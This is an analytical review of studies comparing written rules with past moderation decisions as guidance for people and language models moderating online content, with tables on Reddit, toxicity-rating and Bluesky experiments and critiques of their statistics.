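The toxicity ratings came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 17,280 people. Each person rated 20 comments drawn at random from 107,620 comments on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. People disagreed a great deal. When Perspective, a widely used program for scoring toxicity, rated a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Tuning existing classifiers to individual raters improved accuracy by 86%, and tuning them to demographic groups improved it by 22%.

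A decision-maker in this task therefore needs to know whose rating to predict. In the rules condition, GPT-4 Turbo got a list of indicators of what people commonly find toxic. Such a list can give little information about how people who have been harassed online differ from people who have only watched it happen. In the cases condition, the model saw how people in the relevant group had rated similar posts. Precedents may have helped largely because they showed the model that group's views, and the result doesn't show how precedents would compare with a policy the group had written itself.

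### How GPT-4 Turbo reached a decision

In 2023 the model read all the retrieved cases in one prompt and wrote its own final decision. In 2025 it read a past comment with the moderator's decision and answered only "relevant" or "not relevant". A vote based on the decisions in the relevant cases then determined the outcome, as it did for human participants, so the model could no longer tally the precedents and decide otherwise.

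The model's judgment of a comment could still influence which cases it selected, because the prompt showed the past decision before the question about whether the case was relevant. A model that would remove the comment could label removed past comments relevant and kept ones irrelevant. Chen and Zhang could have prevented this by hiding each decision until the model had made its selection.

In the rules condition, the model assessed whether each rule on the list applied and gave a verdict, all in a single answer, so one error could decide the outcome. In the cases condition, it made as many as 15 small judgments, and the vote could cancel out some of its errors. Because the conditions differed in procedure as well as material, a fairer rules condition would have taken the majority of 15 verdicts from the model, which would have shown how much of the gain came from voting.

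### Results

The table gives the gain in accuracy from rules to cases, in percentage points.

| Decision-makers | Four of the groups | The fifth group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.0 to 23.3 | 3.3 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.8 to 32.9 | 10.6 (not significant) |

Precedents helped people in the four groups considerably more than they helped the crowd workers of 2023, whose gains were about 10 points. Chen and Zhang had changed the test cases and one of the tasks as well as the participants, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether group membership caused the larger gains. But precedents did help people who knew the forums, which answers the objection that they helped in 2023 only because the workers were outsiders who couldn't understand the forums' rules.

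With cases, people and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally accurate overall, and the difference was not significant. With rules, people did slightly better than the model. The model therefore gained more from cases mostly because it started from a lower score. Chen and Zhang suggest that it scored lower with rules because the participants belonged to the groups and may have absorbed their norms, and because the groups wrote their guidelines for human readers.

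The r/Games results fit the second explanation. With that forum's 27 rules, the model did much worse than people. Chen and Zhang think that people could quickly understand the intent of the rules, while the long text made it harder for the model to apply the right criteria. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may handle a long rulebook better. If so, they would do better with rules alone, and this part of the gain from precedents would shrink even if precedents worked as well as before.

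On r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, the model did slightly better than people in the cases condition. The retrieved comments were often longer and more complex where the model was right and a person was wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect that reading 15 of them for every decision tired people out. Forum volunteers who worked this way might tire too, probably more so over a long shift.

Chen and Zhang conclude that communities that want to automate decisions will probably do better by giving a model their past decisions than by giving it guidelines written for people. The figures support this advice for the four groups with clear gains. Rewriting the guidelines so that a model can follow them might also work, but the experiment did not test this.

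### How firm the numbers are

The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten cases, with about three annotators in each condition. That makes about 30 decisions per condition, so each decision counts for about 3.3 points. The gain of 23.3 points, the largest for humans in the experiment, would amount to seven decisions out of 30. If precedents made no difference and everybody were right half the time, two sets of 30 independent decisions would still differ by seven or more correct answers about one time in eleven.

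Even that calculation is too favorable, because the decisions were not independent. One careless annotator among three can lower a whole condition's average, and ten comments are too few to represent everything a forum's moderators handle. The other human results come from more people. If each participant took part in only one condition and Chen and Zhang spread them evenly, there were about 15 raters per condition in each toxicity group and about seven in each of the other two forums.

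Testing a model on more cases is comparatively cheap, and a draft that Chen and Zhang released in December 2024 also includes a larger run of the model, over six groups. The added cases make the model's figures less dependent on which cases were sampled. They don't make the human figures more reliable, and they can't remove a bias that affects every case, such as a prompt that reveals the past decision.

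The fifth group is hard to interpret because a gain that misses statistical significance may still be real. The model's gain of 10.6 points is about as large as the crowd workers' gain on the comments in 2023, which was statistically significant. But people and the model both gained least in this group, which suggests that the cause lies more in the group's material than in the readers. Perhaps its guidelines already contained much of what could be learned from the past decisions, or perhaps those decisions were too inconsistent to help much. Chen and Zhang warn more generally that past decisions may not be the better guide for marginalised groups or for communities that deal with more sensitive subjects.

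Unfortunately, Chen and Zhang did not calculate a measure of agreement, although they could have, since several people judged the same cases. The 2025 participants probably agreed with one another more when using past cases than when using rules, because they were more accurate with cases and, like the 2023 workers, chose from a shared list of them, but this is only an inference.

### The past cases and the answers came from the same people

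The difference in information between the two conditions matters most for interpreting the 2025 results. People and the model in the cases condition saw decisions by the same moderators or raters who set the reference decisions, while those in the rules condition saw a text that may have left out much of what those moderators or raters did.

Suppose the moderators of the bicycle forum have removed jokes about helmets for years, although no rule mentions helmets. A new helmet joke comes in and the moderators remove it. Someone who has only the rules keeps the joke and is marked wrong, while someone who sees three removed helmet jokes removes it. The second person need not have reasoned any better than the first, because she had information about this forum that the first person lacked.

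The comparison is unfair in that it sets a sample of the moderators' behaviour against a document that was never meant to predict that behaviour in detail. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that guidelines can describe how a community would like to be. The experiment therefore can't show that examples are a better *format* than rules. If a moderator had added "no jokes about helmets" to the rules, the first person might have done just as well. To compare the formats, a researcher could have someone write guidelines from the same past cases, then give one group the guidelines and the other the cases.

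A defender of precedent could reply that providing this extra information is the purpose of precedents. Nobody writes a rule about helmet jokes until somebody notices that the moderators keep removing them, but the record of past decisions already shows that they do. Keeping that record takes the forum almost no work, and a newcomer who wants to decide as its moderators do should consult it. Someone running a forum doesn't care whether the comparison is fair to the rules. For that person, the experiment compares the guidelines and the archive the forum already has, and the archive usually does better.

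Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. The results are good evidence that a decision-maker learns more about a community's practice from its archive than from its guidelines, but poor evidence that people or models reason better from cases than from rules.

Drawing the past cases and the reference decisions from the same moderators causes another problem, which the defender's reply doesn't resolve. Suppose one moderator dislikes helmet jokes and the others would have kept them. A decision-maker who learns from that moderator's removals will reproduce his dislike, and the accuracy score will count this as success if the same moderator decided the test case. Taking the past cases from some moderators and the reference decisions from others would show how much of the gain remains when copying personal habits no longer helps. Alternatively, a panel of community members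 could decide the test cases afresh.

The same problem arises when norms change. NormVio supplied both the past cases and the reference decisions, and it is one snapshot of each forum's moderation, so outdated precedents would barely lower accuracy in the test. In real use, they would pull decisions towards norms that the community has dropped. Chen and Zhang suggest that the software could retire old cases that decision-makers rarely cite. They also suggest that decision-makers could flag a precedent whose outcome they think is wrong, and if the community overturned it, the software would reopen later decisions that depended on it. The experiment did not include any of these steps.

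### Rules and cases together

No condition gave people or the model both the rules and the past cases, which is surprising because Chen and Zhang regard the two as complementary. In their view, rules state a community's general values concisely and help newcomers, while precedents show how to apply those values in a particular situation. They note that some legal systems combine the two and that some forums already include examples in their guidelines. If any forums in the experiment did this, the rules condition already contained a few cases.

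A forum considering precedents already has rules and is unlikely to drop them, so it needs to know whether adding past cases to its rules helps, and by how much. The experiment measured the effect of replacing rules with cases, which could be quite different. If the cases already show everything useful in the rules, a decision-maker with both would do about as well as one with cases alone. But the rules might fill gaps, for example when a comment breaks a rule in a way that no retrieved comment does. Adding the rules could even lower accuracy, because many rules go unenforced and decision-makers who see them might remove comments that the moderators have always left alone.

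Park and colleagues had earlier combined rules and past decisions in another way. They trained a classifier on thousands of past decisions and gave it the text of a forum's rule with each new comment to identify the rule the comment broke. Across all types of rule, their best model reached an F1 score of 78.64 out of 100, which they describe as a 50% improvement over models that ignore context. But every version was trained on past moderation decisions, so their figures don't show how much the decisions add to the rules either.

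Chen and Zhang did not have to choose how to combine rules with binding precedent, and their vote among precedents leaves no obvious place for a rule. A rule could help the decision-maker select precedents by showing which past comments raised the same issue, or it could settle cases where the vote is tied or no precedent applies. But if a rule could overrule the vote, the precedents would no longer be binding, and the decision would again depend on how each person reads the rule.

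## Seeing the cases or being bound by them

The gains over written rules could come from seeing past cases or from being bound by a vote among them. If seeing the cases is enough, a forum can show its moderators a few old decisions alongside its rules and let them decide as before. If the gain comes from the vote, the moderators have to accept some outcomes they would not have chosen.

In both experiments, Chen and Zhang also asked each person in the cases condition for a personal verdict, which did not have to follow the precedents. Comparing this verdict with the bound decision reached by vote helps separate the effect of seeing the cases from the effect of being bound by them.

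### Free verdicts in 2023

| Task | Rules | Cases, free verdict | Cases, bound decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a quarrel | 49.6% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Keep or remove | 50.8% | 47.9% | 61.7% |

Each percentage is a share of 240 decisions. Compared with workers who had only rules, workers who gave a free verdict after seeing past cases were right 10 more times on the quarrels and 7 fewer times on the comments. These differences are too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. The bound decisions were right 13 more times than the free verdicts on the quarrels, which could be luck, and 33 more times on the comments, which is harder to dismiss as luck. The five workers in a group also agreed with each other much more in their bound decisions than in their free verdicts.

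Because the same workers gave both answers, a difference in skill between groups can't explain the gap. On the comments, a worker's free verdict must have differed from the vote of that worker's own precedents at least 33 times in 240. On the bicycle forum, for example, the vote of Ben's precedents was to keep the brake-pad reply, but he would have removed it. The workers seem to have treated "is this old case close enough to count?" and "what should happen to the new one?" as separate questions, and their answers to the first predicted the community's decisions better.

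Chen and Zhang had expected a result like this. They argue that comparing two concrete cases leaves less room for personal interpretation than applying an abstract standard, and that binding removes variation from each worker's own views. They conclude that simply showing people past cases is not enough.

The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. The free verdicts came from people who had just sorted every retrieved case into "precedent" or "doesn't apply", and the sorting may have changed how they read the cases. They also weren't shown any rules, whereas a forum that published past decisions would show them alongside its rules. A cleaner test would give a separate group of workers both the rules and the past cases and ask them to decide without sorting the cases first.

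### Free verdicts in 2025

In four of the five groups, the people in the second experiment did not make better use of cases they were free to overrule, even though they were closer to the groups whose decisions they had to match, which might have helped them.

| Group | Gain over rules, bound | Gain over rules, free |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 points (p = 0.010) | not significant (p = 0.635) |
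| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | 19.1 points (p = 0.019) | not significant (p = 0.360) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points (p = 0.045) | not significant (p = 0.458) |
| r/Games | 16.0 points (p = 0.029) | not significant (p = 0.266) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (p = 0.721) | 20.0 points (p = 0.020) |

Chen and Zhang compared each kind of decision with the rules condition but did not test the two against each other. A significant gain for one and a non-significant gain for the other don't prove that the two differ, especially with about 30 decisions per condition for r/Coronavirus. But the same pattern appeared in four groups and, less clearly, in the 2023 experiment, so it probably isn't due to chance in one sample.

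Binding might help on the toxicity task for another reason. People who find a post equally nasty may still rate it differently when they choose freely, for example giving it a 3 or a 4 on a five-point scale. A bound rating copies the numbers that the reference group gave to similar posts, so it follows that group's scale even if the rater never works out how the group uses it. Chen and Zhang did not test this explanation.

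r/AmItheAsshole went the other way. The target was three annotators per condition for each of three batches of ten comments, so 20.0 points is about 18 decisions out of 90, and the bound gain is about 3. A strict correction for five tests would require p below 0.01, which the 20-point result misses, as do nearly all the bound gains in the table. It may be a fluke.

Chen and Zhang think it may not be, because comments on this forum vary a lot in length and some are very detailed. A similarity search is more likely to match long comments on something incidental. A past comment can also be relevant and still have a misleading outcome. Suppose an old comment on the bicycle forum also told someone he should not own a bicycle, and the moderators removed it because its last line gave his home address. Ben rightly marks it as similar to the brake-pad reply, and the vote, which uses only outcomes,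 then counts a removal that had nothing to do with insults. If he is free to decide, he can discount it. A judge rarely has this problem, because a court's opinion usually explains the decision, so a later court can see which facts mattered.

Nobody has compared free and bound decisions by a model on the same cases. GPT-3.5's decisions in 2023 were free and GPT-4 Turbo's in 2025 were bound, but the models, the cases and one of the tasks also differed. Chen and Zhang left out the free version for GPT-4 Turbo because they could not fit all the precedents into one prompt. That is a little surprising, since GPT-3.5's retrieved cases had fit in a single prompt along with up to two worked examples. They also had a reason to prefer binding for models, because small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer a great deal, and it is harder to see how a model used its examples than to check a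 count of votes.

### Examples in task instructions

Long before these experiments, people who hired crowd workers were advised to put examples in their instructions. That advice is popular, but the evidence for it is limited.

Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, used Amazon Mechanical Turk to test seven common guidelines for writing task instructions. Workers had to extract information from a picture and enter it in a required form, which included shortening a web address. The control instructions deliberately broke all seven guidelines. Each of the other seven versions followed exactly one, such as using bullet points, naming the tools to use or giving examples. Fifteen workers did each version, 120 in all.

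The version with examples differed from the control by 20 percentage points in accuracy. With so few workers, a difference had to be at least 32 points to count as significant, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the advice to give examples. The examples version did score significantly higher, by 40 points, than a version that followed the advice to make every question answerable regardless of the answers to the others. That version also differed from the control by 20 points, so the examples version must have scored 20 points above the control and the other version 20 points below it. Wu and Quinn still advise requesters (the people who post tasks) to give concrete examples, because many workers forgot to shorten the web address and the examples dealt with that step.

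Chen and Zhang cite this experiment as showing that examples can help crowd workers with complex material, which is generous given that it found a non-significant difference on one task. That task also had a known right answer, and workers could see from the examples what a finished entry looked like. Using a removed comment to show what a community does and doesn't allow is harder.

*Prototype tasks* (2017) tested a broader remedy in a field experiment. The researchers suspected that much bad crowd work is the fault of requesters who write unclear instructions and leave out edge cases and examples. Requesters first published a small sample of a task, then read the workers' feedback and revised the design. The revised tasks produced better work than the originals. Because requesters could change anything in response to the feedback, the experiment supports testing instructions on real workers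 but gives little evidence of how much examples contribute.

In both studies, everyone who did a task saw the same instructions. Chen and Zhang stress that the examples in guidelines are chosen when the guidelines are written, so they can't adapt to the case at hand as retrieved cases can. On the bicycle forum, a fixed example about swearing would not help Ana and Ben with the brake-pad reply, but a search would find the carbon-fibre comment. The free verdicts therefore test a stronger form of help than the usual advice to include examples, and even that form did not reliably beat rules. No experiment has compared fixed examples, retrieved cases and binding precedents on the same task.

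### How a vote can raise agreement by itself

Bound decisions agreed with each other more than free verdicts did in 2023. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, because the workers in a group chose from the same list of past cases. The following calculation illustrates this without using data from either experiment.

Suppose two annotators are given the same ten past cases, eight decided "keep" and two decided "remove". Without reading anything, each picks three cases at random as precedents and adopts the majority outcome. There are 120 ways to pick three cases, and "remove" wins only in the 8 that include both removed cases. Each annotator therefore chooses "keep" with probability 112/120, or 93.3%. The chance that the two agree is 0.933² + 0.067², or about 88%.

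If the ten cases split 6 to 4, the minority outcome wins in 40 of the 120 selections, and the annotators agree 56% of the time. We can convert these figures to kappa by assuming that half of the lists lean towards "keep" and half towards "remove", which makes chance agreement 50%.

| Split of the ten retrieved cases | Each annotator follows the list's majority | The two agree | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
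| 5 to 5 | – | 50% | 0 |
| 6 to 4 | 67% | 56% | 0.11 |
| 7 to 3 | 82% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 8 to 2 | 93% | 88% | 0.75 |
| 9 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

These annotators have exercised no judgment, yet their kappa of 0.75 would usually count as "substantial" agreement. They would agree more often if each marked more cases, and always if both marked every case.

The median kappas for bound decisions in 2023 were 0.131 on the quarrels and 0.328 on the comments. Both lie between the rows for 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, so random marking on moderately uneven lists could have produced them. Random marking would also explain why the workers agreed on decisions more often than chance but agreed on which cases were precedents no more often than chance. This does not show that the workers marked cases at random. Chen and Zhang do not state how many cases each worker saw, so the ten is an assumption, as is the choice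 of three. The calculation shows only that a rise in kappa under binding is weak evidence that people have come to share an understanding of a community's norms.

The published version of the 2025 experiment has no agreement figures, but Chen and Zhang write in the introduction to a draft that forum members were more consistent with each other when they used precedents, and that the toxicity raters showed no similar trend. This difference is roughly what one would expect. Past ratings on a five-point scale are usually spread over several values, so a list of them is less likely to have one dominant outcome than a list of kept and removed comments. Two people who select different precedents are therefore more likely to end up with different ratings.

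Someone who values precedent for the sake of equal treatment might not mind any of this. A commenter whose post one moderator removes would like to know that another moderator would have removed it too, and may not care how the forum achieves this. But if equal treatment is the only aim, the forum doesn't need people to select precedents, because a program that copies the majority decision in the most similar cases gives the same answer whoever runs it, and costs less. The reason for asking a person or a model to choose among the cases has to be that it makes decisions more accurate.

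### Why random marking explains the accuracy gain less easily

Because of how Chen and Zhang sampled the 2023 cases, the majority of the ten closest past cases was wrong, or there was no majority, for at least half of the 48 test cases in each task. A worker who marks cases at random tends to follow the majority of the list, as the table shows. Random marking would therefore be at most 50% accurate if the wrong lists were as lopsided as the right ones and there were no ties. The bound decisions were 59.2% and 61.7% accurate, so something other than the make-up of the lists, presumably the workers' choice of precedents, seems to have added information.

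The conditions in that argument matter because ties counted as errors for the baseline. On a list split 5 to 5, the baseline scored zero, while random marking would be right half the time. If many of the baseline's errors were ties, random marking could score well above 50%. For example, if exactly half of the 48 lists leaned 7 to 3 towards the community's decision and the rest either leaned 7 to 3 against it or were tied, random marking would reach 61.7% with about 18 ties and 59.2% with about 14. Those numbers of ties are high but possible.

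Uneven lists could have the same effect. If the lists that favored the right answer did so by 9 to 1 and those that favored the wrong one did so by only 6 to 4, random marking would be right 67% of the time, more often than the workers were. Such a difference could plausibly arise, because a community that usually decides one kind of case in one way will tend to produce long runs of the right answer, and misleading lists may come mostly from areas where its decisions are mixed.

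So random marking could still explain the accuracy gain, but only if the lists have a particular shape, whereas it explains the agreement gain under ordinary conditions. This would be easy to test with the retrieved lists, which Chen and Zhang had. A program could mark cases on them at random thousands of times and record how often the vote matched the community. If the average came out near 50%, the workers' choices of precedent would account for nearly all of the accuracy gain.

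### The oracle and the nearest-neighbour line

In 2025, Chen and Zhang added two reference lines to their charts that help answer the same question. One is again the nearest-neighbour baseline. If people or the model do better than this baseline, their selection of cases has improved the result.

The other line, which they call the oracle, is the best score any selection of the retrieved cases could achieve. For each new case, the oracle is right if at least one retrieved case has the same outcome as the reference decision, because a perfect decision-maker could mark that case alone. Suppose the search returns five comments for the brake-pad reply, three kept and two removed, and the moderators removed the reply. This counts as an error for the nearest-neighbour line, since the vote is 3 to 2 for keeping, but as a success for the oracle. If all five retrieved comments had been kept, the oracle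 would fail too, because no selection of them would support removal. This happened fairly often with one or three retrieved cases, and the oracle came closer to a perfect score with more.

The rules for ties limit what a decision-maker can do. When the selected precedents tie, the procedure adopts the outcome of the closest one. When the decision-maker marks nothing as a precedent, it treats all the retrieved cases as tied and does the same. If Ben reads fifteen comments and rejects every one as irrelevant, the forum will still treat the brake-pad reply like the closest one, whereas a court in his position would say that no precedent governs and decide the matter afresh. When only one case is retrieved, the procedure adopts its outcome whether or not the decision-maker accepts it, so the oracle, the nearest-neighbour line and the people must all get the same score.

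Chen and Zhang note that conflicting precedents can be a sign that the record is insufficient, and suggest that a forum could send such cases to a jury of members. The experiment didn't try this.

The nearest-neighbour baseline matters more in 2025 than in 2023 because this time Chen and Zhang drew the test cases at random without filtering out the easy ones, so part of the gain over rules could come from the search alone. They report no significance test of whether people or the model beat that baseline. The tests they do report compare cases with rules, so they can't show how much the selection of precedents contributed.

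### How many past cases

In their 2025 paper, Chen and Zhang compared retrieval windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 past cases per decision. They found no consistent relation between window size and accuracy, for people or for GPT-4 Turbo, and no step from one size to the next made a significant difference. The abstract nevertheless describes larger windows as beneficial.

Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for the toxicity raters who had not been targets and at about five for r/Coronavirus, while r/Games was still improving at ten. Results were erratic with very small windows, and in two groups accuracy fell at first as the window grew. On r/AmItheAsshole accuracy rose and then fell, and even the best window was not significantly better than rules (p = 0.079). That window was chosen as the best of five after the results were in, so even this p-value overstates the evidence for an improvement.

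Chen and Zhang advise forums to avoid very small windows. A forum that adopts the procedure won't know the right answers in advance, so it can't find the window size at which its accuracy levels off, and a large window is the safer guess. This advice about risk is probably what the abstract means, but the experiment did not find that more cases generally make decisions more accurate.

The comparison also has a weakness that affects the results for people more than those for the model. Everybody judged 15 cases, and Chen and Zhang calculated the results for smaller windows afterwards by dropping the selected precedents that fell outside them. For GPT-4 Turbo this is nearly as good as running the experiment again, because the model judged each past case in a separate prompt and had no memory of the others. A person who reads 15 comments gets tired, and may judge the third differently after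 seeing the twelfth. Someone who saw only five might choose better from those five than the calculated results suggest.

For r/Coronavirus, a window of 15 precedents may have covered most or all of the pool. Chen and Zhang set aside a random tenth of each group's cases as the pool of precedents and another tenth, rounded down to a multiple of ten, for people to judge. People judged ten comments from this forum. If that was the whole rounded tenth, the pool held between 10 and 19 comments. The software would then have been ranking nearly the same comments for every new case, and the nearest-neighbour vote at 15 would have given almost the same answer whatever the new comment contained. That would help explain why accuracy stopped improving at around five.

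More cases also mean more reading. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the longest version of the instructions had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. It was the only version that significantly reduced the share of workers who accepted the task, by 45 percentage points. Fifteen Reddit comments can easily exceed that length, and a moderator would have to read a new set for every decision. Chen and Zhang add that a moderator who works from precedents will see more abusive material than one who works from rules, because many of the retrieved comments had been removed. Some of their participants were also uneasy about reading the full text of other people's old posts.

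## Bluesky's written policy against its past decisions, tested on 2026 models

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested recent models on about 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave each model either Bluesky's written policy or a hundred past decisions as precedents it could overrule. They scored the answers against their own labels and measured how often the models agreed with one another. Chen and Zhang had not measured whether precedents make language models agree.

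### Labels on Bluesky

Bluesky moderates posts mostly by labeling them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* explains that each label, such as "porn" or "rude", has a default action, which users can change for their own feeds. Separate labels take posts down. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, an "unsafe" post is one that needs a label, so a tasteful nude photograph can be unsafe.

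The study uses nine labels. Software normally assigns six of them (porn, sexual, figurative, nudity, graphic media and self-harm). Hive, a commercial image classifier, scores each picture, and Bluesky's program adds a label when a score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Human moderators assign the other three (rude, intolerant and threat). Many of the study's precedents are therefore labels that software applied without anyone considering the post as a judge or forum moderator would.

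### Four sets of posts

Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025 and drew four sets from their collection.

The random set has 1,000 posts from the whole stream. The flagged set has 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over the nine labels. For the lookalike set, software searched 40 million posts for the unlabelled post most similar to each flagged one, to find violations that Bluesky had missed. The researchers describe this set as 1,000 posts, but it has 988 in the public dataset, *ModerationBench*. The last set has 1,000 posts by verified news organisations, universities, government bodies, charities and science accounts, which should need no labels.

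### The reference decisions

Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They started with a pilot of 100 posts and wrote decision rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism. None of them was a professional moderator, and they judged each post without seeing its thread.

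The reported Cohen's kappa is 0.813, which counts as high agreement. Cohen's kappa is the version of kappa for two raters, and it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater used each label. The figure covers all four sets together, which have very different shares of unsafe posts. The last column below gives an estimated kappa for each set, assuming that each annotator flagged about as many posts as were labeled unsafe in the end.

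| Set | Unsafe in the final labels | Initial disagreements | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 31 | 0.41 |
| Flagged | 83.7% | 163 | 0.40 |
| Lookalike | 34.6% | 120 | 0.73 |
| Organisations | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| All four | 30% | 314 | 0.81 |

The same method gives a kappa of 0.81 for the four sets together, so the assumption is probably close to correct. Pooling raises kappa because the annotators easily agreed that a ministry's posts were harmless and that most flagged posts were harmful. In the random set, they disagreed on 31 posts, more than the 27 they finally called unsafe. The study's main results come from this set, so its reference decisions are less reliable than the pooled kappa of 0.813 suggests.

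### The rule prompts

Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into three parts. The *labels* are a 242-word list of one-sentence definitions. The *rationale* is the platform's community guidelines, 1,574 words of principles and protected kinds of expression. The *details* add 1,198 words on what each label covers and which exceptions apply. The researchers tested the labels alone, with either of the other parts, and with both.

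Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' instructions, so the researchers reconstructed some of the policy's details. For the six automated labels, they had Claude Sonnet turn Hive's documentation of what its classifier detects into policy points. For the other three, they borrowed phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. A note under "rude", for instance, exempts harsh posts that contain substantive criticism and no intent to attack. Ana could cite this note to keep the brake-pad reply on the bicycle forum, since the reply criticises dangerous advice, and Ben could answer that the reply also attacks a person.

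When given only the labels, models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%, while adding the rationale helped less. The full policy was therefore a stronger baseline for testing precedents than the forum rules in Chen and Zhang's experiments.

### The case prompts

The researchers kept the label definitions in the case prompts but dropped the guidelines and the details, because a hundred posts with pictures already made the prompts very long. *ModerationPrompts*, an unsigned collection of prompts that appears to belong to the study, describes the example prompt in the same way. The cases condition therefore combined short rules with past decisions, and the researchers did not test the full policy with cases.

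Each model saw ten past posts for each of the nine labels and ten safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues chose the posts in three ways:

- *Random* cases came from a random draw among all the posts with a given label.
- *Typical* cases were the ones closest to the average embedding of all posts with that label.
- *Most similar* cases were the ones closest to the new post, so the prompt changed with every post.

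The random and typical cases were the same for every new post, like fixed examples in a set of instructions. The cases most similar to each post are the nearest equivalent to case law grounding, but the software always supplied ten for each label, and nobody selected the ones that applied.

This design could push a model towards flagging. Ninety of the hundred examples carried a label, although fewer than three in a hundred random posts deserve one. The safe examples came from the organisations' accounts, so none of them showed an ordinary user swearing or joking without getting a label, and none was a close case.

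The third feature affects only the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To keep their prompts short enough, the researchers split the task into three calls, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content, and flagged a post if any call did. If each call independently flagged 2% of harmless posts by mistake, the three together would flag almost 6%. Some of the difference between rules and cases for these models may come from splitting the task.

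### Results on random posts

Majumdar and colleagues mainly compare the full policy with typical cases, the best of the three kinds of case. They report precision, recall and F1, which are enough to work out the number of posts behind each score. All the recall figures for the random set fit a total of 24 unsafe posts. The other three unsafe posts were probably videos, which the models did not judge.

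| Model | Guidance | Unsafe posts found, of 24 | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | Full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Typical cases | 16 | 14 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | Full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| | Typical cases | 22 | 48 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | Full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
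| | Typical cases | 21 | 56 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Gemini's scores, 0.60 and 0.59, differ only because of one extra false alarm. The set is also too small to rank the two kinds of guidance precisely, because finding 16 of 24 unsafe posts is consistent with a long-run recall of about 47% to 82%.

Gemma and GPT-5.6 Terra changed more. With cases, Gemma found six more unsafe posts and wrongly flagged 26 more harmless ones, so its recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92 while its F1 fell. GPT-5.6 Terra found seven more and wrongly flagged 25 more, and its F1 stayed about the same. GPT-5.6 Terra apparently judged each post in one call, so the three-way split can't be the whole reason that cases led to more flagging.

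Which result is better depends on what happens to a flagged post. Bluesky users write about 3.7 million posts a day, based on the researchers' collection, so Gemma would wrongly flag roughly 80,000 a day with the policy and 180,000 with cases. If people review every flag, the additional false alarms would create a lot of work. If a flag only hides a post behind a warning, the platform might accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations.

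Typical cases made Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models less accurate. With the full policy, Qwen3.5 had matched Gemma's F1 of 0.52, but with typical cases it flagged 21.8% of the random posts. Even if it caught all 24 unsafe ones, its F1 was at most about 0.20, slightly below that of Bluesky's own system. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. With typical cases it flagged 23.1% of the posts, so its F1 must have fallen to about 0.20 or lower. Gemma was the only open-weight model that did well with the examples.

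The other sets are less useful for comparing rules with cases. On the flagged posts, all three models in the table scored between 0.91 and 0.93 with either kind of guidance, but flagging every post would score 0.91. On the lookalikes, F1 rose by 0.01 for Gemini and Gemma and fell by 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Terra. On the organisations' posts, GPT-5.6 Terra with cases flagged just under 1%, while the other two models flagged none.

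### The most similar cases did worst

The models wrongly flagged harmless posts most often when given the most similar past cases, which anyone reasoning from precedent would expect to help most. Across the ten models tested with cases, the share of harmless random posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with typical cases, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. Gemma 3, an older open-weight model, flagged more than half of all random posts when given the most similar cases. Gemini stayed below 6% with all three kinds.

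Majumdar and colleagues suspect that similar examples led models to match surface features, such as a word or a type of picture. The way the software retrieved examples makes this likely. If someone on Bluesky writes a cheerful post with a swear word in it, the software looks for the ten closest posts labelled "rude". With so many labelled posts to search, it will probably find ten with the same swear word. It also looks for the ten closest safe posts, but it searches only the accounts of ministries, universities and similar institutions, which rarely swear. The post therefore resembles the rude examples much more than the safe ones, whatever its tone.

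Wrong "rude" labels rose from 523 with typical cases to 1,247 with the most similar ones, accounting for about half of the overall increase. Labels for sexual content also rose sharply in some models. Gemma 3 wrongly applied "sexual" 30 times with typical cases and 176 times with the most similar ones.

A search may do better if it can return both close calls that moderators acted on and close calls they left alone. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two automated systems, Jev and Laya, on Reddit comments and other material, and retrieved the five nearest past cases from the same forum. Precedents helped Jev much more than Laya, which often behaved like a general detector of bad content and was poor at picking the exact rule a comment broke. The failure on Bluesky therefore shows that retrieved precedents can mislead when the record contains no similar posts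 that moderators left alone, not that they fail in general.

### What the cases cost

Gemma took about one second per post with the full policy. It was about 6.5 times slower with typical cases and about 16 times slower with the cases most similar to the post. The typical cases are the same for every post, so a computer can process them once and store the result, but the most similar cases change with each post.

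For the two closed models, the researchers paid the providers' prices to label the whole benchmark.

| Model | Full policy | Random cases | Typical cases | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $41 | $158 | $113 | $494 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $63 | $819 | $2,001 | $2,553 |

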